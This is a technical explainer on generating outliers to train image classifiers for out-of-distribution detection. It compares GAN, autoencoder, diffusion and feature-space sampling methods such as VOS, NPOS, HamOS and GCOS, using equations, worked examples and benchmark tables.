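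The choice matters less when the outliers are widely spread. In a second test, Vernekar and colleagues drew training outliers from the entire square, and both kinds of training worked. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that the two perform similarly on CIFAR images when trained in the same way on real outliers. Their analysis helps to explain why. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that an input comes from the ID data rather than from the training outliers. An ideal network with a reject class gives that class a probability of 1 − *r*(*x*). An ideal network trained towards equal probabilities gives class *k* the probability

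$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,p(k \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

where *p*(*k* | *x*, ID) is the probability of class *k* if the input is in-distribution. Both depend on *r*(*x*), which has no defined value where neither ID data nor training outliers can occur. The loss then places no requirement on the network, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to use training outliers that could fall anywhere in the input space, the opposite of concentrating them at the edge.

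### Near and far outliers on real images

Image experiments give some support for placing outliers close to the boundary. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) generated near-OOD images that look similar to CIFAR-100 photographs but show none of its classes. They selected these images by the disagreement among six classifiers, measured as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. This disagreement is zero if all six are equally undecided between a cat and a dog, but log 2, or about 0.69, if three are certain of a cat and three of a dog. The measure therefore favours images unlike the training data over images that fall between two known classes, which makes it closer to a test for the support boundary. The researchers kept images scoring between 0.4 and 0.8, which excludes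 both likely ID images and very strange ones.

They then trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure, using images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 or the generated images as outliers. The table gives the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs that none of the networks was trained on.

| Training outliers | ResNet-50 | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
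| House numbers (real) | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (real) | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Training on the generated images also helped the ResNet-50 detect outliers that were further away. On house numbers, it raised AUROC from 81.0% to 87.0%, while training on CIFAR-10 outliers raised it to 83.0%. One would expect this if low confidence spreads outwards. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of distance, because the three outlier sets also differ in variety and in whether the images are real. Training on the generated images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by less than one percentage point.

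A classifier trained on distant outliers can fail badly on closer ones. When Lee and colleagues used real house numbers as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, it detected 99.8% of other house numbers while accepting 95% of in-distribution images, but its detection rate on Tiny ImageNet photographs fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. By contrast, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers detected nearly every outlier in all four test collections.

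Training on outliers near the boundary does not reliably improve detection of distant ones either. When Li and colleagues trained a network with real photographs as outliers, it became no better at detecting handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from natural photographs.

### What no choice of outliers can guarantee

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a method that sees only ID data can learn to detect OOD data. They call detection learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, one method approaches the best achievable error for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration. If all possible combinations are considered, detection is not learnable with any useful set of classifiers.

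One reason is that known and unknown classes can overlap. Suppose some photographs could equally show a husky, which the classifier knows, or a wolf, which it does not. The best rule flags these photographs if wolves are common where the classifier is used and accepts them if wolves are rare. The training photographs of dogs are the same in both cases, so no method can make the right choice in both from those photographs alone.

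Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because a finite sample does not determine exactly where the known classes end. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible images of CIFAR-10's size. The researchers conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

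Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that the absence of overlap is not enough, even with no limit on the number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if ID and OOD data are always more than some known distance τ apart. It is then enough for a detector to accept only inputs within τ of a training example. Such a detector never accepts an outlier, because none can be that close, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples. A similar result holds without a gap if the density of either the ID or the OOD data changes smoothly. These guarantees may still be impractical for images, since covering a region with thousands of dimensions can take an astronomical number of examples.

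Generating pseudo-outliers from ID data is still subject to these limits, because Fang and colleagues' results apply to any rule that turns labelled ID data into a classifier. Real outliers, or an image generator trained on other pictures, add information, but only about particular kinds of outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a detector trained to separate ID data from a set of outliers is optimal only if the outliers it meets in use follow the same distribution as that set. Therefore, no placement of outliers can guarantee that a detector will catch every unfamiliar input. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and they think many popular benchmarks have a gap between ID and OOD data.

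## How does a generative adversarial network make boundary outliers?

Nobody can draw the support boundary of a set of photographs by hand, so a method that places outliers there has to locate it from the training images. Lee and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposing goals. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. The discriminator *D* receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each one is real. In the standard version, both networks work on one objective:

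$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]$$

The discriminator raises this value by giving real images a high probability and generated images a low one. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. With ideal networks and unlimited data, training ends when the generator reproduces the ID distribution and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Such a generator would be useless for making outliers, because its cat images would look like real ones. Lee and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the generated images away from the known classes.

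### Three networks, one objective

Their joint objective covers the generator, the discriminator and the classifier, whose weights are θ:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{confidence}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]}_{\text{realism}}$$

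The first two terms make up the classifier's loss, which is outlier exposure with generated images in place of collected ones. The confidence term is zero when the classifier gives a generated image the same probability for every class. The realism term is the standard GAN objective.

The classifier lowers the confidence term by becoming less confident about the generated images, and the generator lowers it by moving towards images on which the classifier already has low confidence. The two therefore cooperate, and only the discriminator is trained against the generator.

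An example with invented numbers shows why this should lead the generator to make images near the boundary. Suppose a typical ID image has a divergence of 1.85, as in the earlier ten-class example. The generator's loss for one image is log(1 − *D*) plus λ times the divergence.

| Position of the generated image | *D* | Divergence | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the ID data | 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.16 | −0.51 |
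| At the edge | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| Far away | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With λ = 1, the generator's loss is lowest at the edge of the ID data. With λ = 0.1, its loss is lower among the ID data than at the edge, and its images would be mislabelled cats and dogs. λ also sets how strongly the classifier learns from the generated images, so changing λ to move the images changes that strength too.

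Lee and colleagues justify using the confidence term in place of density by treating the ID density at an image as roughly the exponential of the image's divergence. This is plausible if the classifier is confident only where data are common. It fails where known classes overlap, because an ordinary photograph that could show either a cat or a dog also has a lower divergence.

Training repeats three updates:

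1. Draw random numbers and real images, and change the discriminator to raise the realism term.
2. Draw new random numbers, and change the generator to lower log(1 − *D*) plus λ times the divergence.
3. Draw new random numbers and labelled images, and change the classifier to lower the classification and confidence terms.

Lee and colleagues' argument that this procedure must converge does not hold. They state that the procedure steadily lowers the objective, but the first update raises it.

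### What the first results showed

The table gives the share of outliers that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected while accepting 95% of ID images, using the maximum softmax probability as its score. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs. The last row adds a diversity term, which penalises similarity between generated images in the same batch.

| Training outliers | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
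|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 13.6% | 14.0% |
| Real house numbers | 99.8% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Generated | 25.4% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| Generated, with diversity term | 13.2% | 44.8% | 49.1% |

The generated images helped with all three collections, unlike the real house numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.1% to 81.4%. Generated outliers raised a house-number classifier's detection of LSUN images from 46.3% to 98.9%. Images from an ordinary GAN, without the confidence term, often helped too, but less.

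These results are now mainly of historical interest. Training on generated outliers raised the network's AUROC on LSUN from 40.7%, which is worse than chance, to 75.1%, but the network still failed to detect 61% of LSUN images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues tested in 2020 rejected 49% of outliers on average without any outlier training.

The method also relied on real outliers more than it appears to. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each test dataset to choose λ, the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported the best test result for each method.

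### Reversing the generator

It seems odd to train a classifier on generated images about which it is already unsure. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, kept the same terms but made the generator maximise them, which pushes it towards images about which the classifier is confident. The generator also raises log(1 − *D*), which favours images that the discriminator easily recognises as generated.

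| | Lee and colleagues | Sricharan and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|
| Images the generator seeks | Realistic ones that leave the classifier unsure | Unrealistic ones that make the classifier confident |
| Generator and classifier | Cooperate | Oppose each other |
| Generator and discriminator | Oppose each other | Cooperate |

Only the reversed version is adversarial to the classifier. Its generator searches for samples on which the classifier is wrongly confident, and the classifier's next update reduces its confidence on them. This search resembles the inner attack of explicit adversarial training, but it does not start from an existing image or limit the distance from one.

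The reversal requires a different measure of confidence for the generator, which could otherwise raise the divergence KL(𝒰‖*p*) without limit by pushing the probability of any class towards zero. Sricharan and Srivastava gave the generator KL(*p*‖𝒰) instead, which can't exceed log *K*, or 2.30 for ten classes. They kept KL(𝒰‖*p*) for the classifier because it pushes confident predictions towards uniform more strongly.

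Neither of the generator's two terms pulls its images towards the training data, so this method doesn't specifically target the boundary. Sricharan and Srivastava see this as an advantage because the images can come from a much larger space. The risk is that the generator will mostly produce meaningless patterns, since a ReLU network may confidently misclassify a great many of them. In a test on handwritten characters, the reversed generator instead produced well-defined fragments of characters, while Lee and colleagues' version produced what looked like complete ones. When the test outliers were photographs of clothing, the reversed method performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on such photographs.

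For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Sricharan and Srivastava reported an average AUROC across house numbers, ImageNet photographs and LSUN about 12 points higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method. This is a large gain for a change of sign, but it comes from one short workshop paper, and the later comparisons described below used Lee and colleagues' version.

### Gaps in the boundary

Vernekar and colleagues tested whether Lee and colleagues' generator covers the whole boundary, using two Gaussian classes on a plane, where the coverage can be seen directly. After much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data, but they missed much of the boundary and varied too little to improve detection.

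Lee and colleagues had published a similar figure in which the generated points surrounded the data. But Vernekar and colleagues point out that the classifier in that figure had already learned from outliers scattered around the data, so it could guide the generator to the edge. In real use, nobody has those outliers in advance.

The generator's objective helps explain the gaps. For a fixed classifier and discriminator, its loss is the average of each image's score, so the loss is lowest when every image sits at the best-scoring point. The discriminator then learns to recognise images from that point, but the generator can move them all to another point instead of spreading them out. This loss of variety, known as mode collapse, is a common failure of GANs. The diversity term counteracts it by comparing images with one another, but in the results above it doesn't always help detection.

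Vernekar and colleagues expected the generator's coverage to be worse in higher dimensions, since it had failed even in two. Gaps in coverage matter because the classifier may not learn to have low confidence there.

### Covering the boundary with an autoencoder

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, by the same group, replaces the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. In this pair of networks, an encoder compresses each image to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code and the image's class. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the code has eight numbers and each image has 784 pixels. As the code varies, the decoder's output traces an eight-dimensional surface within the space of all images. The method assumes that real digits lie close to this surface, so an image can fall outside the ID data in two ways.

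One way is to step off the surface. The derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code form a matrix *J* with 784 rows and eight columns, and the columns give the directions along the surface. The other 776 directions are perpendicular to it. The method picks a random unit vector *v* among them and forms

$$\tilde{x} = x + s\,v, \qquad J^{\top}v = 0$$

where the step length *s* is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Every training image serves as a starting point, so the outliers are as spread out as the training data. The steps mostly alter the background, because pixels that rarely vary in real digits contribute most to the perpendicular directions.

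The other way is to stay on the surface but leave its populated part. For each class, the method fits a Gaussian to the codes of the training images, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then finds the distance *r* within which 95% of the codes lie, measured relative to their spread, and samples codes at exactly that distance:

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = r^2$$

The decoder turns these codes into images from the low-density edge of the class. These outliers have distorted strokes instead of altered backgrounds. A classifier with a reject class then trains on both kinds of outliers.

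The table compares FPR95 on MNIST for an ordinary network with the maximum softmax probability, Lee and colleagues' GAN method and the autoencoder method.

| Outliers | Ordinary | GAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

The result on letters is impressive, and accuracy on the digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. Training on the GAN outliers gave worse results than training without outliers in all three tests. On unfamiliar digits, the nearest outliers tested, the autoencoder outliers also gave worse results than none. This may be because a handwritten 7 is a clean drawing, so it resembles neither a 1 with an altered background nor a badly distorted 1.

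The comparison does not show that better coverage caused the improvement, because the autoencoder method also used a reject class and the GAN method did not. The researchers also tuned their settings partly on real outliers, letters in printed fonts, which may have helped with handwritten letters.

Some of the perpendicular steps are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 9 of 255 brightness levels, and a step of 0.1 changes it by about one. Explicit adversarial training uses changes of similar size but keeps the original label. A person could still read the digit after such a small change, so labeling the image an outlier may teach the classifier to reject slightly noisy digits, which are examples of covariate shift.

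Covering all 776 directions around every training image would take a huge number of samples. A few were enough in experiments on MNIST and small pictures of clothing, but those experiments used only greyscale images.

### Other uses of GANs

Researchers in open-set recognition, where a classifier must label known classes and reject unknown ones, had begun to use GANs slightly earlier. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced G-OpenMax, in which the generator receives a code for the class it should draw. Mixing the codes of several classes produces images between those classes. The method keeps a mixed image if an ordinary classifier doesn't assign it to the class with the largest share of the mix, and then trains a second classifier to put the kept images in a reject class.

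A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes like 8 and 9. On handwritten characters, G-OpenMax was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate at recognising unknown classes than the same method without generated images. On natural images, Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement, and the generated mixtures of classes tended to look like a single class.

Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, started from a real image instead. An encoder *E* turns the image *x* into a code, and the method then searches for a nearby code *z* that minimises

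$$\|z-E(x)\|^2 + \log\left(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(G(z))}\right)$$

The first part keeps the new image similar to the original, and the second lowers the classifier's output for every known class. With three classes, the second part is 8.0 when the outputs are (8, 0, 0) and 0.14 when they are all −3. Like Lee and colleagues' generator, the search targets images that the classifier doesn't assign firmly to any class, so it isn't adversarial to the classifier. Starting from many different photographs should give more varied outliers.

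The gains were modest. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, a reject-class network trained on 6,400 such images had an AUROC of 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The scores varied by more than that difference across random choices of classes.

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) used the discriminator as the detector, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues later did. Its generator and discriminator work with features, the internal numbers that an already trained classifier computes from an image. Features are much easier to generate than pixels.

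A perfect generator would make the discriminator useless as a detector, because the features it generates would be indistinguishable from those of ID images. Kong and Ramanan therefore keep the discriminator from the stage of training that best separates ID data from a set of real outliers. The main version of OpenGAN also trains on real outliers, while a simpler version, OpenGAN-0, uses them only for this selection.

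OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.7% for the maximum softmax probability, but the outliers used to select its discriminator came from the same unknown classes as the test outliers. A stronger test used Tiny ImageNet as ID data, selected the discriminator on one outlier collection and tested it on others. The AUROC was still at least 93%. On street scenes, where the task is to flag pixels that show unfamiliar objects, OpenGAN-0 scored only 70.9%, slightly below the maximum softmax probability. Adding real outliers to the training raised this to 88.5%, but most of the gain came from the real data, since a detector trained on real outliers alone reached 86.1%.

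### What replaced GANs

Later methods dropped GANs because they are hard to train on detailed images and tend to produce too little variety. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead samples outliers from a simple distribution fitted to the network's features, which have far fewer dimensions than pixels, and it needs no generator. The paper compares these outliers with GAN outliers in object detection, where a network locates and names the objects in a picture. On one pair of datasets, FPR95 was 60.9% with GAN outliers, 56.9% with the energy score and no outliers, and 47.5% with sampled features. On street scenes, GAN outliers beat the energy score alone, 57.0% to 60.1%, but sampled features reached 44.3%.

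The other replacement is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many steps. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) say in *Dream the Impossible* that diffusion models avoid the unstable training and mode collapse of GANs. They also reran Lee and colleagues' method on larger tasks.

| ID data | Training outliers | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | None | 48.1% | 87.6% |
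| | GAN | 85.4% | 79.5% |
| | Diffusion | 38.8% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.2% | 79.0% |
| | GAN | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| | Diffusion | 40.3% | 78.9% |

The GAN outliers made both detection and classification worse. The drop in classification accuracy suggests that many generated images resembled the known classes, but poor tuning could have the same effect, and the researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival method. The diffusion model also had a large data advantage because it was trained on five billion captioned images, while the GAN learned only from the in-distribution data.

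## How are outliers sampled in a model's feature space?

A feature vector has far fewer values than the image it comes from. In Wide ResNet-40-2, a common network for CIFAR-10, the penultimate layer, just before the class outputs, reduces an image's 3,072 values to 128 features. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough to estimate the 8,256 separate covariances of a Gaussian over these features. A Gaussian over pixels would have 4.7 million, and its samples would not look like photographs.

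The drawback is that the layers below the chosen one never process the outlier. If they give a fox the same features as a dog, the later layers can't separate the two, whatever outliers they are trained on. People also can't check a sampled vector by looking at it, and it may not correspond to any possible image. For example, many networks take their features from ReLU units, which never output negative values, but a Gaussian sample can contain them. Some later methods therefore decode the sampled features into images, which the whole network can process.

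### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

Du and colleagues call their method Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS). It assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. Each training step has five parts:

1. Add the current batch's features to a queue for each class and drop the oldest ones.
2. Compute the mean of each class, μ<sub>k</sub>, and the shared covariance Σ.
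3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one.
4. Pass the kept vectors through the last layer and compute their energy scores.
5. Update the network to separate these energies from those of ID inputs.

The shared covariance averages over all *N* examples in the queues, where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the feature vector of example *i*:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^{\top}$$

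The last part uses a logistic loss, with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>):

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log \sigma(-\phi(E(x)))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(v)))\right]$$

Here φ is a small network that turns an energy into a score, which should be positive for outliers and negative for ID data. Unlike ordinary training, this loss does not leave the energies free to shift by a constant. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues added it to the usual loss with a weight of 0.1, but only from two thirds of the way through training, because early features separate the classes too poorly for a good fit. The trained φ also provides the detector's score.

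### A worked case with one feature

Suppose a network has a single feature. Four cats have the values 4, 5, 5 and 6, and six dogs have −7, −5, −5, −5, −5 and −3. The means are 5 and −5. The squared distances from the means add up to 2 for the cats and 8 for the dogs, so the shared variance is 10/10, or 1. This is higher than the cats' own variance of 0.5 and lower than the dogs' variance of 1.33.

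The least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies about 4 standard deviations from the mean, so the cat outlier will be near 1 or 9. If the Gaussian fits, only about one real cat in 16,000 is that far from the mean, so treating such a point as an outlier does little harm.

Suppose the last layer outputs the feature *v* for cat and −*v* for dog. The last two columns use φ(*E*) = |*E* + 5| − 2, which two ReLU units can produce.

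| Feature | Energy | φ | Probability of being an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (typical cat) | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1 (outlier) | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 9 (outlier) | −9.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Energy alone would not work here, because the outlier at 9 has lower energy than any of the cats. The same problem arises with more features. When the last layer is linear, energy is a concave function of the features, so it cannot be higher on every side of a class than at its centre. VOS can separate a class from outliers on every side only because φ can reject energies that are too low as well as too high.

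In 128 dimensions, a typical draw from a Gaussian is about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 draws is about 14.1 standard deviations away, only 25% farther. The outliers are therefore close to ordinary data, and a small error in fitting the Gaussian could place them within it.

### How well VOS works

Du and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six outlier collections. Compared with using the energy score without training on outliers, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% on the Wide ResNet and from 27.4% to 22.5% on the DenseNet. Accuracy on the Wide ResNet fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%. The best competing detector, which uses no outliers, reached 27.3% on the Wide ResNet and 23.1% on the DenseNet, so VOS's lead on the DenseNet was small.

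It is less clear how much the careful sampling contributes. In an object-detection test, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.7% without outliers and 88.7% with VOS. Using Gaussian noise vectors unrelated to any class as outliers gave nearly half of that gain, reaching 86.0%. Adding noise to ID features did much worse, at 68.0%, probably because many of the noisy features still resembled ID data.

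### Distances instead of a Gaussian

Real classes may be lopsided or fall into several clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS) therefore measures how isolated a feature vector is by its distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* typically a few hundred. It selects the most isolated training examples of each class, draws many candidates from a narrow Gaussian centred on each one, and keeps the candidate that is furthest from its own *k*-th nearest neighbour.

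With *k* = 3, the cats at 4 and 6 in the example are each 2 away from their third-nearest neighbour, while those at 5 are 1 away. NPOS would therefore start from 4 and 6. If it drew candidates at 5.7, 6.4 and 7.1 around the cat at 6, their distances to the third-nearest cat would be 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, and it would keep the candidate at 7.1 because that distance is the largest.

NPOS also changes the losses. Its φ takes the whole feature vector as input instead of the energy, so it can learn a boundary of almost any shape. The classification loss pulls each example towards a central vector for its class, which makes the classes more compact. In use, the detector discards φ and scores an input by its similarity to these central vectors. The outliers can therefore help only by changing the features that the network gives to real images.

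The main test used CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions, fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes. Two control experiments help separate the effect of sampling from that of the classification loss. The table gives the average FPR95 over four outlier collections.

| Sampling | Ordinary classification loss | Compact-class loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (VOS) | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour (NPOS) | 17.9% | 5.8% |

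The new sampling made little difference with the ordinary loss but a large difference with compact classes. The comparison in the left column is rougher because VOS also kept its own outlier loss and score there. The paper reports accuracy for three of the cells, all between 94.1% and 94.8%.

NPOS had a smaller advantage over Gaussian sampling when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were used. Its FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for Gaussian sampling with the same classification loss, and both had an AUROC of 91.2%. Gaussian sampling did better on both scenery datasets.

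NPOS also did well without a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was 10.2%, compared with 27.9% for VOS. But the NPOS network was trained for 500 epochs, while the ordinary networks in the same comparison were trained for 100.

The method takes slightly longer to train than VOS, at 30.8 minutes versus 30.0 on the 100 classes, but it is sensitive to some settings. With 600 candidates around each selected example, FPR95 was 19.3%. It fell to 5.8% with 1,000, the value used for the headline result, and rose again to 10.6% with 1,400.

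### Chains between classes

Both methods sample around the edge of each class. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this produces outliers with too little variety. Their method, HamOS, starts between classes instead. It scales all feature vectors to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and pairs each class with each of its four nearest neighbours. For each pair, it starts a chain of samples midway between the two class means, which would be at 0 in the cat and dog example.

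For a point *z* between classes *A* and *B*, the method averages the distances to the *k*-th nearest example of each class:

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_k(z,A)+d_k(z,B)\right]$$

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling technique, then treats the point as a particle moving over a landscape of height −log *P*(*z*). Each round gives the particle a random push *q*, follows its motion for three small steps, and computes its total energy *H* = −log *P*(*z*) + ‖*q*‖²/2, which is unrelated to the energy score. The method accepts the new position with probability min(1, *e*<sup>*H*(old) − *H*(new)</sup>), but rejects any point that is much more likely than the starting point to belong to a known class. After five rounds, it uses all the positions as outliers, which gives a mixture of nearer and more distant ones.

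Li and Zhang fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five outlier collections for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. CIDER is the feature-grouping loss that HamOS also uses, but the CIDER results here come from training without outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
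| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS leads NPOS on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative figure of 27.17%. The comparison with CIDER comes closest to testing the effect of the outliers alone, although HamOS also keeps an ordinary classification loss. In that comparison, the outliers helped on all three tasks, but only slightly on ImageNet. No method was best on every measure in near-OOD tests with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

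Other ways of sampling the chains also worked, and Li and Zhang conclude that the distance measure matters most. They report that their method takes about as long as VOS and NPOS. As printed, their outlier loss has the opposite sign to the loss in outlier exposure, so it would train the model to make confident predictions on outliers. The sign may be a misprint.

### Steps in unusual directions

Features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A step of 1.5 from the mean is only 0.3 standard deviations in the first direction but three in the second. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS) steps in low-variance directions, much as the autoencoder method stepped off the surface of realistic digits.

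For each class, GCOS finds the directions that together account for 90% of the variance and sets them aside. It then moves from the class mean μ along one of the remaining directions *u*:

$$v = \mu \pm \alpha u$$

To choose the step length α, GCOS measures the Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations, for a held-out set of ID examples. It uses binary search to find the step lengths that reach the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances, then picks a random length between them. GCOS fits each class separately, so it would use the cats' own variance of 0.5. If the cats' features were Gaussian, the outliers would fall between 6.4 and 6.8 or between 3.2 and 3.6, much closer to the cats' mean than those of VOS. About 5% of real cats would be at least as far from the mean as the nearest of these outliers.

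With 128 Gaussian features, the two percentiles are about 12.5 and 13.0 standard deviations. A real example reaches that distance through small deviations in many directions, but GCOS can put the whole distance into one direction. The resulting outlier has an ordinary total distance but an extreme value in a direction where real examples hardly vary.

The main tests used outliers that resemble the in-distribution (ID) data: digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts and eye diseases absent from training. The recoloured digits still belong to known classes, so the digit test measures sensitivity to covariate shift. The table gives AUROC.

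| Task | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 85.6% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Dog breeds | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Industrial parts | 94.9% | 80.4% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Eye diseases | 69.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

The repeated runs weaken the case for GCOS. Their mean is below the main result on three of the four tasks, and below VOS on the digits and dogs, although the paper gives no repeated runs for VOS. The paper also scores VOS by plain energy instead of φ, which may understate VOS's performance. GCOS had no clear advantage on the usual distant outliers for CIFAR. On 100 ImageNet classes, its average AUROC was 94.3%, against 94.1% for VOS.

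The search in GCOS takes longer as the number of classes grows. On one workstation graphics card, it took 36 milliseconds per batch for 10 classes, 380 milliseconds for 100 and 3.8 seconds for 1,000. At about 1,600 batches per epoch, the search would add roughly ten minutes to each epoch for 100 classes.

### Going further out

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARES* (Auxiliary Range Expansion for Outlier Synthesis) that outliers near the ID boundary differ too little from ID data to represent unfamiliar inputs, so they do not try to keep outliers close to the data. Their method blends training images with fractal patterns, then mixes the features of pairs of blended images. It fits a single Gaussian to all the mixed features, regardless of class, samples from it, and keeps the unlikely samples as outliers.

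A single Gaussian for both classes is much wider than a separate one for each class. Fitted to the ten cats and dogs without blending them, it would have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and the least likely of 10,000 draws would be near −21 or 19. Points between the two classes would have high probability density, so the method would be unlikely to place an outlier there.

ARES treats the blended images as ID data when it trains the network to separate energies. The network thus learns to accept odd-looking cats as well as reject outliers, which might make it less likely to flag covariate-shifted images as outliers. The fractals are additional images, but they are easy to generate and show no particular class. Jung and colleagues report that this approach improves detection without an extra generator.

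### When outliers land among real data

If an outlier has the same features as a real cat, the loss gives the same point two opposite labels. The network can then only predict something between the two labels or distort its features to separate the outlier from the cat. VOS seems to have had this kind of problem on the industrial parts, where it raised FPR95 from 27.7% to 70.8%. The GCOS paper attributes such problems to the Gaussian assumption in general, and its two-dimensional map of the features shows some round classes and some elongated ones. Another possible cause is the small training set, since 1,319 images are few for estimating a covariance matrix with 8,256 entries.

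VOS can also be unstable. In Li and Zhang's CIFAR-10 test, the FPR95 of VOS had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across runs, compared with less than one point for NPOS and HamOS. Their plot of the features shows some VOS outliers inside the known classes, although such plots can distort distances.

Outliers sampled without a Gaussian assumption can still overlap with ID data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS outliers while a network learns new classes over time, notes that some can lie among the training examples. It therefore replaces a squared-error loss with a Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so that a few mislabelled points have less influence. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* reports that detection worsened when the candidates had a very large variance, and attributes this to overlap with ID data.

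### How adversarial is the sampling?

The outliers adapt to the network as it trains. VOS refreshes its feature queues with every batch, so when training pulls a class's features together, the fitted Gaussian shrinks and the next outliers move inwards. This keeps them close to the current features, where they should be fairly hard to separate from in-distribution data.

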